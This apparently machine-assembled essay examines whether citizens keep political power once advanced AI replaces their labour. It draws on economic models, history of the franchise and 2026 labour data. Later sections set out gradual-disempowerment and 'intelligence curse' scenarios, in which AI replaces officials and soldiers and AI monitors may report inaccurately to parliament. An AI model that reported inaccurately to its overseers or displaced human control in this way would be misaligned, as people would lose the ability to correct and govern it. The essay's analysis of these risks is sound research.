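# Will Human Political Power Outlast Economic Power After Advanced AI?

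## What would it mean to keep political power without economic power?

Advanced AI would be AI, with robots where needed, that can do nearly all economically valuable work more cheaply than people can. Nobody has built it yet, but if somebody does, governments and employers will no longer need most adults' labour. Some writers expect people to lose political influence as well, because a government that does not need its people's work or taxes has less reason to act on their wishes. Others think that votes and laws could continue anyway. The dispute is also about who gets the income from machine production, since people without jobs will need some of it to live.

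### Economic power and political power

Economic power is the ability to affect others by supplying or withholding work, money or property. Hollywood's screenwriters used it in 2023, when they struck for nearly five months and won a contract that stopped studios from treating AI-generated content as source material (journalist Chris Dorrell, *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*).

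Political power is the ability to decide or change what the state does. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), divide it into de jure and de facto power. De jure power comes from law. A pensioner with a vote has as much of it as a surgeon or a steelworker. De facto power comes from what a group can do, whatever the law allows. Polish workers in August 1980 could not vote their government out, but they shut the shipyards, and their strikes forced the state to allow independent trade unions.

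Advanced AI would take away the leverage workers get from being able to strike. It would not by itself end anyone's right to vote, and people who own shares or land would still have economic power. The people most at risk are therefore those who have little to withhold except their work. It is an open question how much political power their votes would give them once they can no longer use strikes as leverage.

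### What is left when wages stop mattering

Households get income from wages, property and transfers, which are money or services that the state gives people without buying anything from them. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) define a country's disposable income roughly as transfers plus what remains of wages, returns on capital and earnings from AI services after taxes and payments to foreign owners. A household that owns almost nothing has only wages and transfers to live on. Dorrell cites International Monetary Fund research on British households in which the workers with the highest incomes got the smallest share of their income from wages.

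The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. It can fall to almost nothing even as wages rise. Suppose a country earns 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. Later, with machines doing nearly everything, it earns 10,000 and pays 90 in wages. Workers can buy 50% more, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to under 1%. If they all stopped working, hardly anyone else would notice, and a tax on their pay would raise very little relative to the size of the economy.

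*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the economic reasoning for such an outcome. In its model, either people or computers can do any piece of work, and each piece takes a certain amount of computation, or compute, to replicate what a person does. Compute keeps growing, but the number of people does not. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless the supply of that work grows too. Restrepo suggests energy, logistics, food and science as examples. Other work, perhaps hospitality or the arts, is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing indefinitely with a fixed amount of it. A fixed number of people cannot supply ever more bottleneck work, so machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people.

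From then on, a worker's labor is worth the compute it saves. No employer will pay an accountant more than it costs to run a machine that does the same accounts. But the machine uses compute that could do something else, so the accountant's work still has a price. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the machine would cost, since otherwise machines would replace them. Wages therefore settle at a positive level and stay there while output grows with compute.

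Restrepo estimates that a brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, so ten billion brains perform at most 10^28, while the long-run limit for computers might be 10^54. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, which would still have to grow roughly 100,000-fold to match the present population's brains, even on the low estimate.

One objection is that people will want human therapists, teachers or judges however good the machines become. Restrepo replies that this preference only raises the amount of compute needed to win customers over, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better machine diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. This reply is persuasive about medicine but less so about judges, because people may care both who decides a case and how well they decide it.

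Restrepo also proves that total wages end up higher than before AI. In the proof, a group of workers withdraws to a zone without AI and produces as before. Since they could earn their old wages there, the market outside must be paying them at least as much. This holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI also needs land and energy, and the AI economy would bid for both. Restrepo concedes this but replies that AI would help expand the supply of such inputs. The result also applies only to total wages, and workers in individual trades can lose badly when a machine takes over the last task that only they could do.

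### When wages collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a gloomier conclusion from similar assumptions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can perform every task that people can.) In their model, automation gradually moves from simpler tasks to more complex ones. Each advance makes the economy more productive, which raises wages for the work that only people can do, but it also pushes displaced workers into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. Wages rise at first because the productivity effect is stronger, then fall once the crowding of workers outweighs it.

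Wages can start falling abruptly as automation spreads. In one modelled example, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. People still have a sixth of all tasks to themselves when the fall begins. Building more machines delays the fall because extra capital makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

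Korinek and Suh simulate several versions of the race:

- If human tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it in 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If machines get there in five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If AI quickly takes a large block of tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains, wages collapse and begin to recover around year nine.
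- If automation continues at its traditional pace and never finishes, wages keep rising along with output.

Workers do worse if the model includes scarce minerals or energy. Wages then eventually fall to the return on capital, even if some tasks are never automated. Society could also keep labour scarce by reserving enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest and judge. But reserving them by law would require political power, which people might lose.

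The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In Korinek and Suh, wages "collapse" to what a machine earns for the same work, not to zero. In their equations, this is also what people would earn if no task had ever been automated. Restrepo's finding that total wages rise is likewise a comparison with an economy that has no compute. Workers today already earn more than they would in either baseline because they have machines to work with, so their wages could fall a great deal without contradicting either result. In both models, the labour share approaches zero once machines can do everything and keep multiplying.

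### Who owns the rest

Income that does not go to workers goes to the owners of capital, and capital is distributed far more unequally than earning power. The basic reason, according to Growiec and colleagues, is that each person has only one brain, while capital can accumulate without limit and be inherited.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, estimate it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. They found no direct estimate for shares, so they calculated one from the holdings of broad groups in 2023. That year, the wealthiest 1% owned 54% of the shares that American households held, and the bottom half owned 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than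 they own.

If every household held the same mix of assets, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as labour's share of income fell to zero. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise even further, because the poorer half of Americans keep about half of their wealth in housing, and cheap houses aren't useful for making chips or robots. These projections assume that governments do nothing to reduce inequality.

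### How far the premise holds in 2026

People have not lost their economic power yet. American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, though other figures were weaker. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, and that hourly wages rose 3% while prices rose 3.7%. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that job growth over the year averaged only 71,000 a month. But the economist Dean Baker told the agency that, with almost no net immigration, even slower job growth is enough to keep unemployment from rising. A shortage of workers therefore explains much of this weakness at least as well as falling demand for labour does.

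In US businesses outside farming, the labour share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.7% in the third quarter. On a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

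The American labour share began to fall around 2000, long before today's AI, so its decline is not good evidence that the collapse described in the models has begun. Recent figures also don't suggest that the economy is shedding workers. Output per hour grew 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, against a long-run average of 2.2%, and total hours worked rose a little. Still, workers have less protection against a further fall than they had a generation ago, and the share has moved in the direction the theory predicts.

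Forecasts of when the full version might arrive vary widely. Trammell and Patel cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined estimate was that machines would be able to do all human work just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, guessed in 2023 that AI might match people in 5 to 20 years.

### Three questions that get run together

Humans could "keep power" after advanced AI in three senses, and keeping it in one sense does not guarantee keeping it in the others. Citizens could still control the state, so that elections and protest change what it does. The state could still control its territory and the AI companies, so that the companies obey its laws and pay its taxes. And transfers could reach the people who no longer earn an income.

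A democracy could have honest elections but no AI companies of its own. Its voters might elect a party that promises everyone an income, but the machines and their profits would be abroad. The citizens would still control the state, but it could not tax the companies and would have little to pay out. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make this situation more common, because a robot factory does not need a skilled local workforce and can go wherever taxes are low.

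A dictatorship could use a robotic army to guard every data centre in the country, with the companies doing exactly as the government tells them. Nobody else would have a say, and the ruler could spend the proceeds on palaces.

People can receive payments even if they do not control their government and their government does not control the companies that fund it. An unelected government might host data centres for a company it is too weak to regulate, accept whatever fee the company offers, and hand out some of the money to prevent unrest. The residents can buy food, but they cannot vote for higher payments, and the government cannot make the company keep paying.

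The first two do not guarantee the third either. In a capable democracy, most voters might own enough shares to live on and decline to support the minority who own none.

The answers can also conflict. Dorrell warns that a government that collects a large surplus from technology companies and shares it out may come to respond to a narrower set of corporate interests, so the money that funds transfers could weaken voters' control over the government.

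## Did people win the vote because their work and military service were needed?

Forecasts that automation will push states back towards dictatorship rest partly on the claim that ordinary people got the vote because those in power needed their work, their taxes or their service in war. If so, democracy may not last once machines can supply all of that. But European countries extended the vote in stages over more than a century, to groups with very different kinds of leverage, and scholars still disagree about why elites agreed to it.

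### A promise that nobody believes

Poor voters tend to want higher taxes on the rich, so it is puzzling that rich elites ever let them vote. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites feared revolution and could not have prevented one by conceding less.

In their model, a small elite holds power and a poor majority can overthrow it, but only in certain years, when a slump or a lost war has brought people onto the streets together. A revolt in such a year always succeeds. The poor take over the country's capital, though the fighting destroys part of it. If the elite offers nothing, the poor revolt when:

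share of the economy that survives the revolt > share of income the poor already get

In a hypothetical country of 80 poor families and 20 rich ones, total income is 10,000 a year. Each poor family earns 50, so the poor together get 40%. If a revolt destroyed half the economy and the poor families shared the remaining 5,000, each would get 62.5, more than it earns now. The elite could offer the poor money to prevent a revolt. If it can tax incomes at 50% and share out the revenue equally, a poor family keeps 25 of its earnings and receives 50, for a total of 75, more than it would get by revolting.

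The elite will pay only in years when it fears a revolt. If such years come once in ten, a poor family can expect 75 in one year and 50 in the other nine, an average of 52.5, so it does better to revolt while it can. If the poor have the vote, they set the tax themselves and get 75 every year. The elite would prefer to pay only now and then, but the poor don't believe its promise to keep paying, so it gives them the vote to save what it can of its property.

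A group that can cause trouble all the time may therefore get payments without political power. If the dangerous years came more often than every second year, the poor family's average would rise above 62.5 and money alone would keep the peace. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and a strong labour movement, got Bismarck's welfare programme long before it got a government answerable to voters. (German men could vote from the 1870s, but their parliament could not appoint ministers.) In Britain and France, where unions were weak, elites gave up more power. South Korea and Taiwan also redistributed land when their rulers feared communism, and did not become democracies until much later.

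Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected their formal result about exactly when elites give way, but the condition for revolt does not depend on it.

### Captain Swing and the election of 1831

Fear is hard to measure, but economists have tried to do so using a wave of rural violence in England. From August 1830, farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money and food from farmers. Many of the threatening letters sent to farmers and landowners were signed by an invented avenger, Captain Swing. Most of the violence happened between two general elections. The second, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on a bill to reform Parliament, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed.

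Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each extra riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats that reformers won, after allowing for earlier election results, local patronage and the kinds of work people did. In the average constituency, the riots account for about five points of the rise in the reformers' share from 42.9% to 56.6%.

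Labourers may have rioted more in places that already leaned towards reform. The unrest spread by road from Sevenoaks in Kent, so to address this problem Aidt and Franck used each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks to help predict how many riots it had. This method, and another that compares similar constituencies, gave effects two to five times as large. Riots did not predict how a place had voted in 1830, before most of them happened, and riots more than 50 km away made no clear difference. It would be hard to get much better evidence from an election that old.

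Violence also seems to have helped bring about democracy elsewhere. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports research which found that riots caused by drought in Africa raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points.

The English farm labourers who rioted still could not vote after the 1832 Act. The Act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mostly by adding people with property. Fielding, in *The 'Great' Reform Act of 1832*, describes its purpose as giving middle-class men the vote so that working-class men need not have it. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model badly. In their model, giving the vote to a minority of the poor has no value as a commitment, because the new voters still cannot outvote the rich. The Whigs seem instead to have divided their opponents by using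 the vote to win over the better-off among them.

Members of Parliament also reacted differently from voters. The bill passed a crucial stage in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck found that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members more than fear of violence did. Riots in towns had some influence, but riots in the countryside had none, perhaps because many members did not live in the rural places they represented. Self-interest also mattered, since members were more likely to support the bill if their county stood to gain seats.

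A famous quotation used to support the revolution theory is weaker evidence than it looks. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying that the aim of reform was to prevent "the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024) shows in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that they joined remarks from two occasions, and argues that by "revolution" Grey meant universal suffrage, not an uprising. The context supports Osborne, because Grey was promising a change small enough to leave the country's institutions intact. Grey was still conceding reform under pressure, but he hoped it would prevent democracy.

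### What conscripts got

The case that military service mattered is strongest for taxes. In *Taxing the Rich*, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage (2015) followed top income tax rates in 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. They found that mass mobilisation, in which a country at war put at least 2% of its people in uniform (a threshold given in the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth*), went with an increase of 15 to 17 percentage points. They found no evidence that extending the vote raised top rates. Scheve and Stasavage (2012) had found much the same for inheritance taxes in *Democracy, War, and Wealth*.

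In 1913 a Briton with £10,000 a year, a very large income, paid 8% of it in tax, and by 1918 paid 42.5%. For someone on £100, the rate rose from 5.4% to 9.9%. In Canada, the finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917. The government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax in July, while unions called for the "conscription of wealth".

Scheve and Stasavage think an argument about fairness caused these increases in taxes on the rich. The argument was that if the state makes some people risk their lives, those who stay at home and prosper should give up something too. They reject the explanation that governments simply needed the money, because the most financially desperate countries were not the ones that taxed the rich. Dorr and Shin (2020) add in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources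 to resist.

None of this shows that conscription won people the vote. Conscripts may instead have needed the vote to get something in return for their service. In one of Scheve and Stasavage's estimates, mass mobilisation raised top tax rates by about 24 percentage points in countries with competitive elections and by hardly anything elsewhere, although a second method gives a smaller gap. Soldiers did help bring about democracy in Germany in 1918, but by mutinying.

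Mass armies have also been declining for decades, because accurate long-range weapons made them less useful. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973. Americans kept the vote, but top tax rates fell steeply in the following years. Scheve and Stasavage connect the two, arguing that without a mass war the left lost its most persuasive case for taxing the rich. Similarly, people who lose the leverage their work gives them might keep their votes but gain less from voting.

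### Taxpayers and skilled workers

Another group of theories treats the vote as part of a bargain over taxes. In these theories, elites widen the franchise when they want something valuable that they cannot pay for alone. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* applies this idea to the 1832 Act. People pay taxes more willingly when they have some control over how the government spends the money, so the government gets a larger and more reliable income. The Act gave the vote to townsmen who occupied property worth £10 a year and were worth taxing, and Parliament brought in an income tax ten years later. The bargain depends on the government needing the money, which is why oil states matter so much to this debate.

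Employers may also have benefited from democracy. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) divides industrial history by the kind of worker factories needed. The first factories relied on unskilled labour. Wages were low, profits were high, and at most the well-off could vote. Around 1900, electric motors and assembly lines raised demand for semi-skilled and skilled workers. Wages rose, and the Gini coefficient in the North Atlantic economies fell from 0.5 or more in the late nineteenth century to about 0.3 by the mid-twentieth. The rich had less to fear from poor voters once incomes were more equal, and businesses gained from the schools and health care those voters demanded.

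Boix's account undermines the simplest version of the pessimists' premise. Manchester's mill owners needed workers to run their mills, but the workers still had no vote. Whether the work paid well enough to narrow the gap between the classes seems to have mattered more.

The timing also makes it hard to argue that employers conceded the vote to get educated workers. In Britain, Parliament gave many urban workingmen the vote in 1867, before committing itself to schooling for everyone in 1870, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% to 100% by 1900. In France, primary school enrolment rose from 51% to 68% under an emperor, so rulers who want skilled workers can build schools without sharing power. The need for skills better explains why employers came to tolerate democracy than why they conceded it.

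### Reformers with reasons of their own

Some elites may have widened the vote because they expected to benefit. In a 2004 theory summarised by Aidt and Franck, the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that elites wanted to shift public spending from favours for particular groups to services that benefit everyone. A politician can win over 300 voters with jobs and contracts, but there are not enough of these for 30,000 voters, so promising clean water makes more sense. Rich people who were losing out on favours would gain from the change, particularly if they shared a water supply with everyone else.

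Party rivalry may also explain why the vote was extended. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a reform more radical than the Liberal one they had just helped to defeat, and some historians think they did this to win the new voters' gratitude. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt it, because the reform increased the electorate by 145% in the boroughs but only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and the party lost the next election. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable after the Hyde Park riots of 1866, and each wanted to set the terms. But politicians sometimes misjudge voters, so the Conservatives may still have expected the reform to win them votes.

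Democracy may have resulted from rulers' mistakes more often than any of these theories allow. In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman reviewed democratisation since 1800 and concluded that rulers' deliberate choices could explain at most a third of cases. In the rest, rulers blundered while trying to hold on to power. They called elections they expected to win, started wars they lost, or began small reforms that got out of hand. If Treisman is right, leverage still matters, because somebody has to be ready to take advantage of the mistake. But what elites needed from the public would be a poor guide to when democracy arrives.

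Acemoglu and Robinson also reject the idea that elites were simply persuaded by Enlightenment ideals. Educated Europeans everywhere could read Rousseau and Thomas Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet German and Swedish elites held out decades longer than British and French ones. Swedish conservatives gave way in November 1918, amid revolution in Russia and Germany and mass protests at home. This is a good argument against ideals as the main reason poor men got the vote, but it works less well for women's suffrage.

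### Votes for women

British suffragettes cut telegraph lines and bombed railway stations, but Acemoglu and Robinson accept that the suffragettes never posed a serious threat of revolution. They attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changing attitudes. They also think the rich had less reason to resist because votes for women would not move much money from rich to poor.

The strike and conscription accounts do not explain women's suffrage much better. Women did not win the vote by a general refusal to work, and the armies of the First World War did not conscript them. British women first gained the right to vote in parliamentary elections in 1918, which some people credit to their war work, but Parliament left out women under 30, who had done much of the work in the munitions factories. Frenchwomen did similar war work and could not vote until 1945, while women in New Zealand had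 been voting since 1893.

So women won the vote without being able to force men to grant it. Men who already had the vote elected the parliaments that extended it to women. This is encouraging for people who may one day have little to bargain with, but women were never in the position that advanced AI would create, because no society could have done without their paid and unpaid work. Their success shows that a group can win political power without threatening to withdraw its work, but not that it can do so when its work is no longer needed.

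### Which kinds of leverage depend on work

Advanced AI would remove some of these mechanisms almost completely. Most people would lose the power to strike and their place in any bargain over taxes, although the owners of AI companies would have a great deal to offer in one. Employers would no longer have an interest in a healthy and educated workforce. Robot armies would end what remains of soldiers' claim on the rich.

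Revolt is different, because the condition for it can hold even when nobody needs the poor's work. Losing their wages would give people more reason to rebel. If the poor's share of income fell from 40% to 5%, even a revolt that destroyed nine-tenths of the economy would pay. The Swing rioters were in a somewhat similar position, with machines taking over part of their work, and they still frightened voters. Regular troops had to stop them because the local militia could not cope.

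But the 2000 model assumes that a revolt succeeds when conditions are right. In their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson add that elites share power only when repression would be worse for them than sharing it. Machines that could put down an uprising would therefore weaken the pressure to share power more than machines that could do the rioters' jobs.

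The remaining motives do not depend on human labour. Parties could still compete for votes, and people could still believe that everyone should have one. Elites would have reason to support public services as long as they had to share air and water with everyone else, though AI might make it easier for them to buy their way out.

### Why rich democracies have lasted

People who already have the vote may not need the same leverage to keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can take the vote back, arguing that people are harder to exclude once they have formed parties. But the vote is a believable commitment only if something stops the elite from revoking it, and that has not always been the case. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and lost its republic to Louis Napoleon's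 coup a year later.

Voting may itself help to build that protection by helping people organise, since it is harder to take the vote from an organised population than to withhold it from a scattered one. In *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, Aidt and Leon-Ablan find that places which gained representation in 1832 went on to send more petitions, partly because people there had become better organised.

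Wealth seems to protect democracy too. Boix counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 a head, and a third were in countries between $2,500 and $5,000. None was in a country above $10,000. Boix gives two main reasons. Rich people mind taxes less as they get richer, so losing an election matters less to them. Elections also push politicians to deal with new hardships before they become a crisis.

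This is the best evidence that democracy could outlast the conditions that produced it. But every rich democracy in the count also needed its workers, so the record cannot show whether wealth or workers protected these democracies. Under full automation, rich countries would for the first time not need their workers. The count also stops in 2007, before the elected government of Hungary, a fairly prosperous country, began weakening its courts and press.

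Some of Boix's own reasons would survive automation better than others. An elite made vastly richer by AI could worry less about taxes. But elections correct problems only if politicians answer to voters, and Boix warns that the owners of AI could use their money to outweigh the majority. Firms that hire few people may also see little point in paying for everyone's schools and health care.

Boix thinks AI might help democracy in one respect, because digital assets are easy to move abroad, and owners who can leave have less to fear from voters. But in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the harder it is to tax the rich, the less the poor gain from voting, and the less likely the vote is to prevent a revolt. Owners might accept elections mainly because elections could no longer cost them much.

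## Why might citizens lose political power once AI replaces their work?

Democracy could survive AI replacing people's work if the rich became less opposed to elections, which Boix thinks is possible. Pessimists expect elections to threaten the rich more than they do now, and the rich to have less reason to tolerate them. These pessimists agree that governments and employers listen to people partly because they need them, but disagree about who would take power away from the public and whether it could happen without anyone intending it.

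### Less to fear and more to lose

In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites shared power when they feared a revolt and could tolerate what voters would do. The simplest argument is that full automation would weaken both reasons for sharing power, so elites might stop. People would lose the leverage that work and military service gave them, and elites could use machines to detect unrest and break up protests without relying on people who might side with the crowd.

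The rich would also have more to lose in elections. Poor farmers often demanded land reform because people can split an estate into plots and keep farming it. Industrial owners had some protection from such demands because splitting up a car factory would mostly ruin it. After full automation, most income would come from investments or the state, and a government could move money from rich to poor without interrupting anyone's work. A large class of people without wages would have good reason to vote for that.

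Cheaper repression could make a large difference to what the poor receive. In the model in *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), elites set redistribution at exactly the level that prevents a revolt. If a revolt may fail, a rough version of that level is:

share of income the poor must get = chance that a revolt succeeds × share of the economy that survives it

Suppose half the economy would survive a revolt and go to the poor. If the revolt were certain to succeed, the elite would have to leave the poor with half of all income to prevent it. If machines cut the chance of success to one in a hundred, half of one percent would be enough, or less if rebels expected to be punished for failing.

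This explains why a dictatorship might survive better than why a democracy would become one. In a working democracy, the police and the army answer to the elected government, so the rich would have to capture that government before they could use its machines against voters. Until then, voters can have the state tax capital or buy it. The state can enforce taxes, so it does not have to rely on anyone's generosity.

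Owners also depend on the law more than this argument allows. A shareholder's claim to a data centre is a legal right that courts and police enforce. If people lost their legal rights as soon as they were no longer needed, idle shareholders would be in as much danger as idle voters. Pessimists can answer that people obey the law today partly because overturning it takes many accomplices, and that a plotter with an automated army would need very few.

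Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracies arose and lasted, and adds a threat separate from the loss of work. Democracies have tended to make better-informed decisions than dictatorships, and AI that gathers and sifts information for a dictator could remove that advantage. The review also cites evidence that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a finding that only a fifth of democracies that start becoming more autocratic avoid a breakdown. Those 42 countries still needed their workers, which suggests that needing workers isn't enough to protect a democracy. This makes it harder to say how much protection automation would remove.

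Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt drove democratisation, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, since people can threaten revolt without guns. The Swing rioters frightened English voters mostly by burning haystacks and smashing machines. If von Knebel is still right, the case that citizens will lose power depends less on AI making repression easier and more on it ending mass armies and skilled workforces.

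### Being needed as a form of control

The thesis of gradual disempowerment, set out by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if nobody sets out to take power from them. The paper distinguishes two ways people control institutions. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting. Implicit control comes from institutions needing people to run, and it works even when nobody is thinking about politics.

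A state needs people in several roles, and each gives them some implicit control:

- **Taxpayers.** A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and productive. If AI companies pay most of the tax, it has more reason to look after the companies.
- **Soldiers and police.** A government cannot do too much harm to the families its forces come from, or those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order.
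- **Officials and judges.** People write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use their discretion. AI could draft laws too complex for a citizen to follow without another AI to explain them.

Governments would have good reasons to automate all of these roles. AI officials could work faster and cost less, and they would not take bribes or build private followings. A country that refused to automate might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect many of the steps to look like improvements, with less crime and better public services. Elections could continue throughout, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, until the politicians themselves decided very little.

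How much implicit control people have today is hard to establish. Kulveit and colleagues say its importance is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can measure what would happen if people lost it. The history of voting rights partly supports the idea that being needed gives people political power. Some groups did gain from being needed, but women won the vote without a general strike or a serious threat of revolution. The incentives to automate government are easier to document than the loss of influence expected to follow.

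*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, briefly argues that people would still have explicit control because they will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues already grant that voting may continue, so this argument does not settle whether votes would still change what the state does.

A stronger reply is that AI might make a vote in parliament count for more than it does now. At present, thousands of officials and police officers carry out a law, and they may ignore or bend it. Machines that reliably did what the law required would leave less room for that. This works only if members of parliament can check what the machines are doing. Kulveit and colleagues think such checks may also depend on AI, in which case parliament would need a way to tell whether the checking systems were reporting accurately.

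*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes a different assumption, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people slowly lose control. If progress stalled while governments still needed human engineers or soldiers, those people would keep some leverage, though other citizens would benefit less.

### Why one institution might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can undermine one another as easily as they can correct one another. If the economy stopped serving people, the state might therefore fail to step in, and public opinion might fail to restrain the state. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. An AI company could likewise use its profits to lobby for looser rules and persuade the public that automation is good for them. The looser rules would bring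 in more profit, which the company could spend on more lobbying and persuasion.

Culture would protect people less if it depended less on them. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it has tended to die out with them, which limits the damage. AI systems that write and spread ideas could keep such an ideology alive after its human followers were ruined. This is the most speculative part of the theory.

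Suppose wages vanish and the government pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI. People can buy food, but the government gains economic leverage over them, because they depend on it for income and it no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since it deals with an economic failure by putting extra strain on politics. Other remedies have the same problem. A government that protects people from manipulative AI media gains power over what they hear, and giving voters more direct control makes the state more vulnerable to whoever can manipulate voters.

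A working democracy may still be able to protect people whose work no longer gives them power. In many countries, pensioners already live largely on state payments, and politicians are afraid to offend them. Dependence on the state does not by itself take away people's political power, so the argument that they will lose it holds only if something also weakens the vote.

### The intelligence curse

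In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine say that "powerful actors", meaning states, companies and other organisations with large resources, care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they can use votes or believable threats to affect whether the powerful keep their positions.

AI would remove the financial reason for companies and states to invest in people. Technology companies have given programmers free gourmet meals and done their laundry because they could not make money without them. States build schools and courts partly because educated people with secure property pay more tax. Once AI does the work, neither kind of spending brings a return. Some people object that parents will always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine reply that nobody powerful would have a reason to fund the school,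 even though the demand would exist. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse" and suggest watching for a large rise in the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes as a sign that it is taking hold. In 2022, that share was 11.5% in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The second reason applies differently in dictatorships and democracies. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolt hopeless, and they add that a dictator who buys off an angry population can stop paying once the danger has passed. But they think democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse, and they do not claim that AI abolishes the vote. Their example is Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil.

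The conclusion that powerful actors "won't invest" in people is stronger than its premises, because an elected politician who wants to keep the job has a reason to pay for schools even if schooling no longer raises tax revenue. Leaders with an incentive to neglect people may also be unable to get away with it. Neglect follows fairly directly from that incentive in a dictatorship, but in a democracy it requires a further step, such as AI companies buying so much influence that votes stop mattering.

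Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives, but argue that incentives prevail in the long run. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and that industrial societies became freer. They also describe how scarce bronze weapons kept power in the hands of a few chariot-riding warriors until plentiful iron made it possible to arm much of the population, and inequality fell.

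These examples make the argument plausible, but Drago and Laine chose them because they fit. A fair test would also count the societies that resisted a new incentive. We can also learn little from changes on the scale of bronze and iron about how quickly a modern constitution would fail.

*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI. It accepts the pessimists' reasoning and urges parliaments to act before governments lose the incentive to help their citizens. If incentives decided everything, a later government would repeal the tax, so the case for acting early depends on institutions holding out against incentives for a while, as people who trust in votes and laws have argued.

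### An elite that needs nobody

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a worst case as a "tail risk", meaning that it is unlikely but catastrophic. Carvalho argues that the rich have depended on other people's labour throughout history. A feudal lord could exploit peasants but still needed them, as well as a steward, a blacksmith and a butcher. Those ties brought obligations and some fellow feeling.

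Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, uses the profit to buy food and hire cooks and gardeners, and pays tax at several points. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to build robots that grow its food, cook its meals and build its houses. The family would no longer need employees or customers. Since nothing would be bought or sold, the state would have no wages, sales or profits to tax. An elite like this would have no material interest in anyone else's welfare and no incentive to support a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment from the state to everyone. It might also undo public education, health care and pensions.

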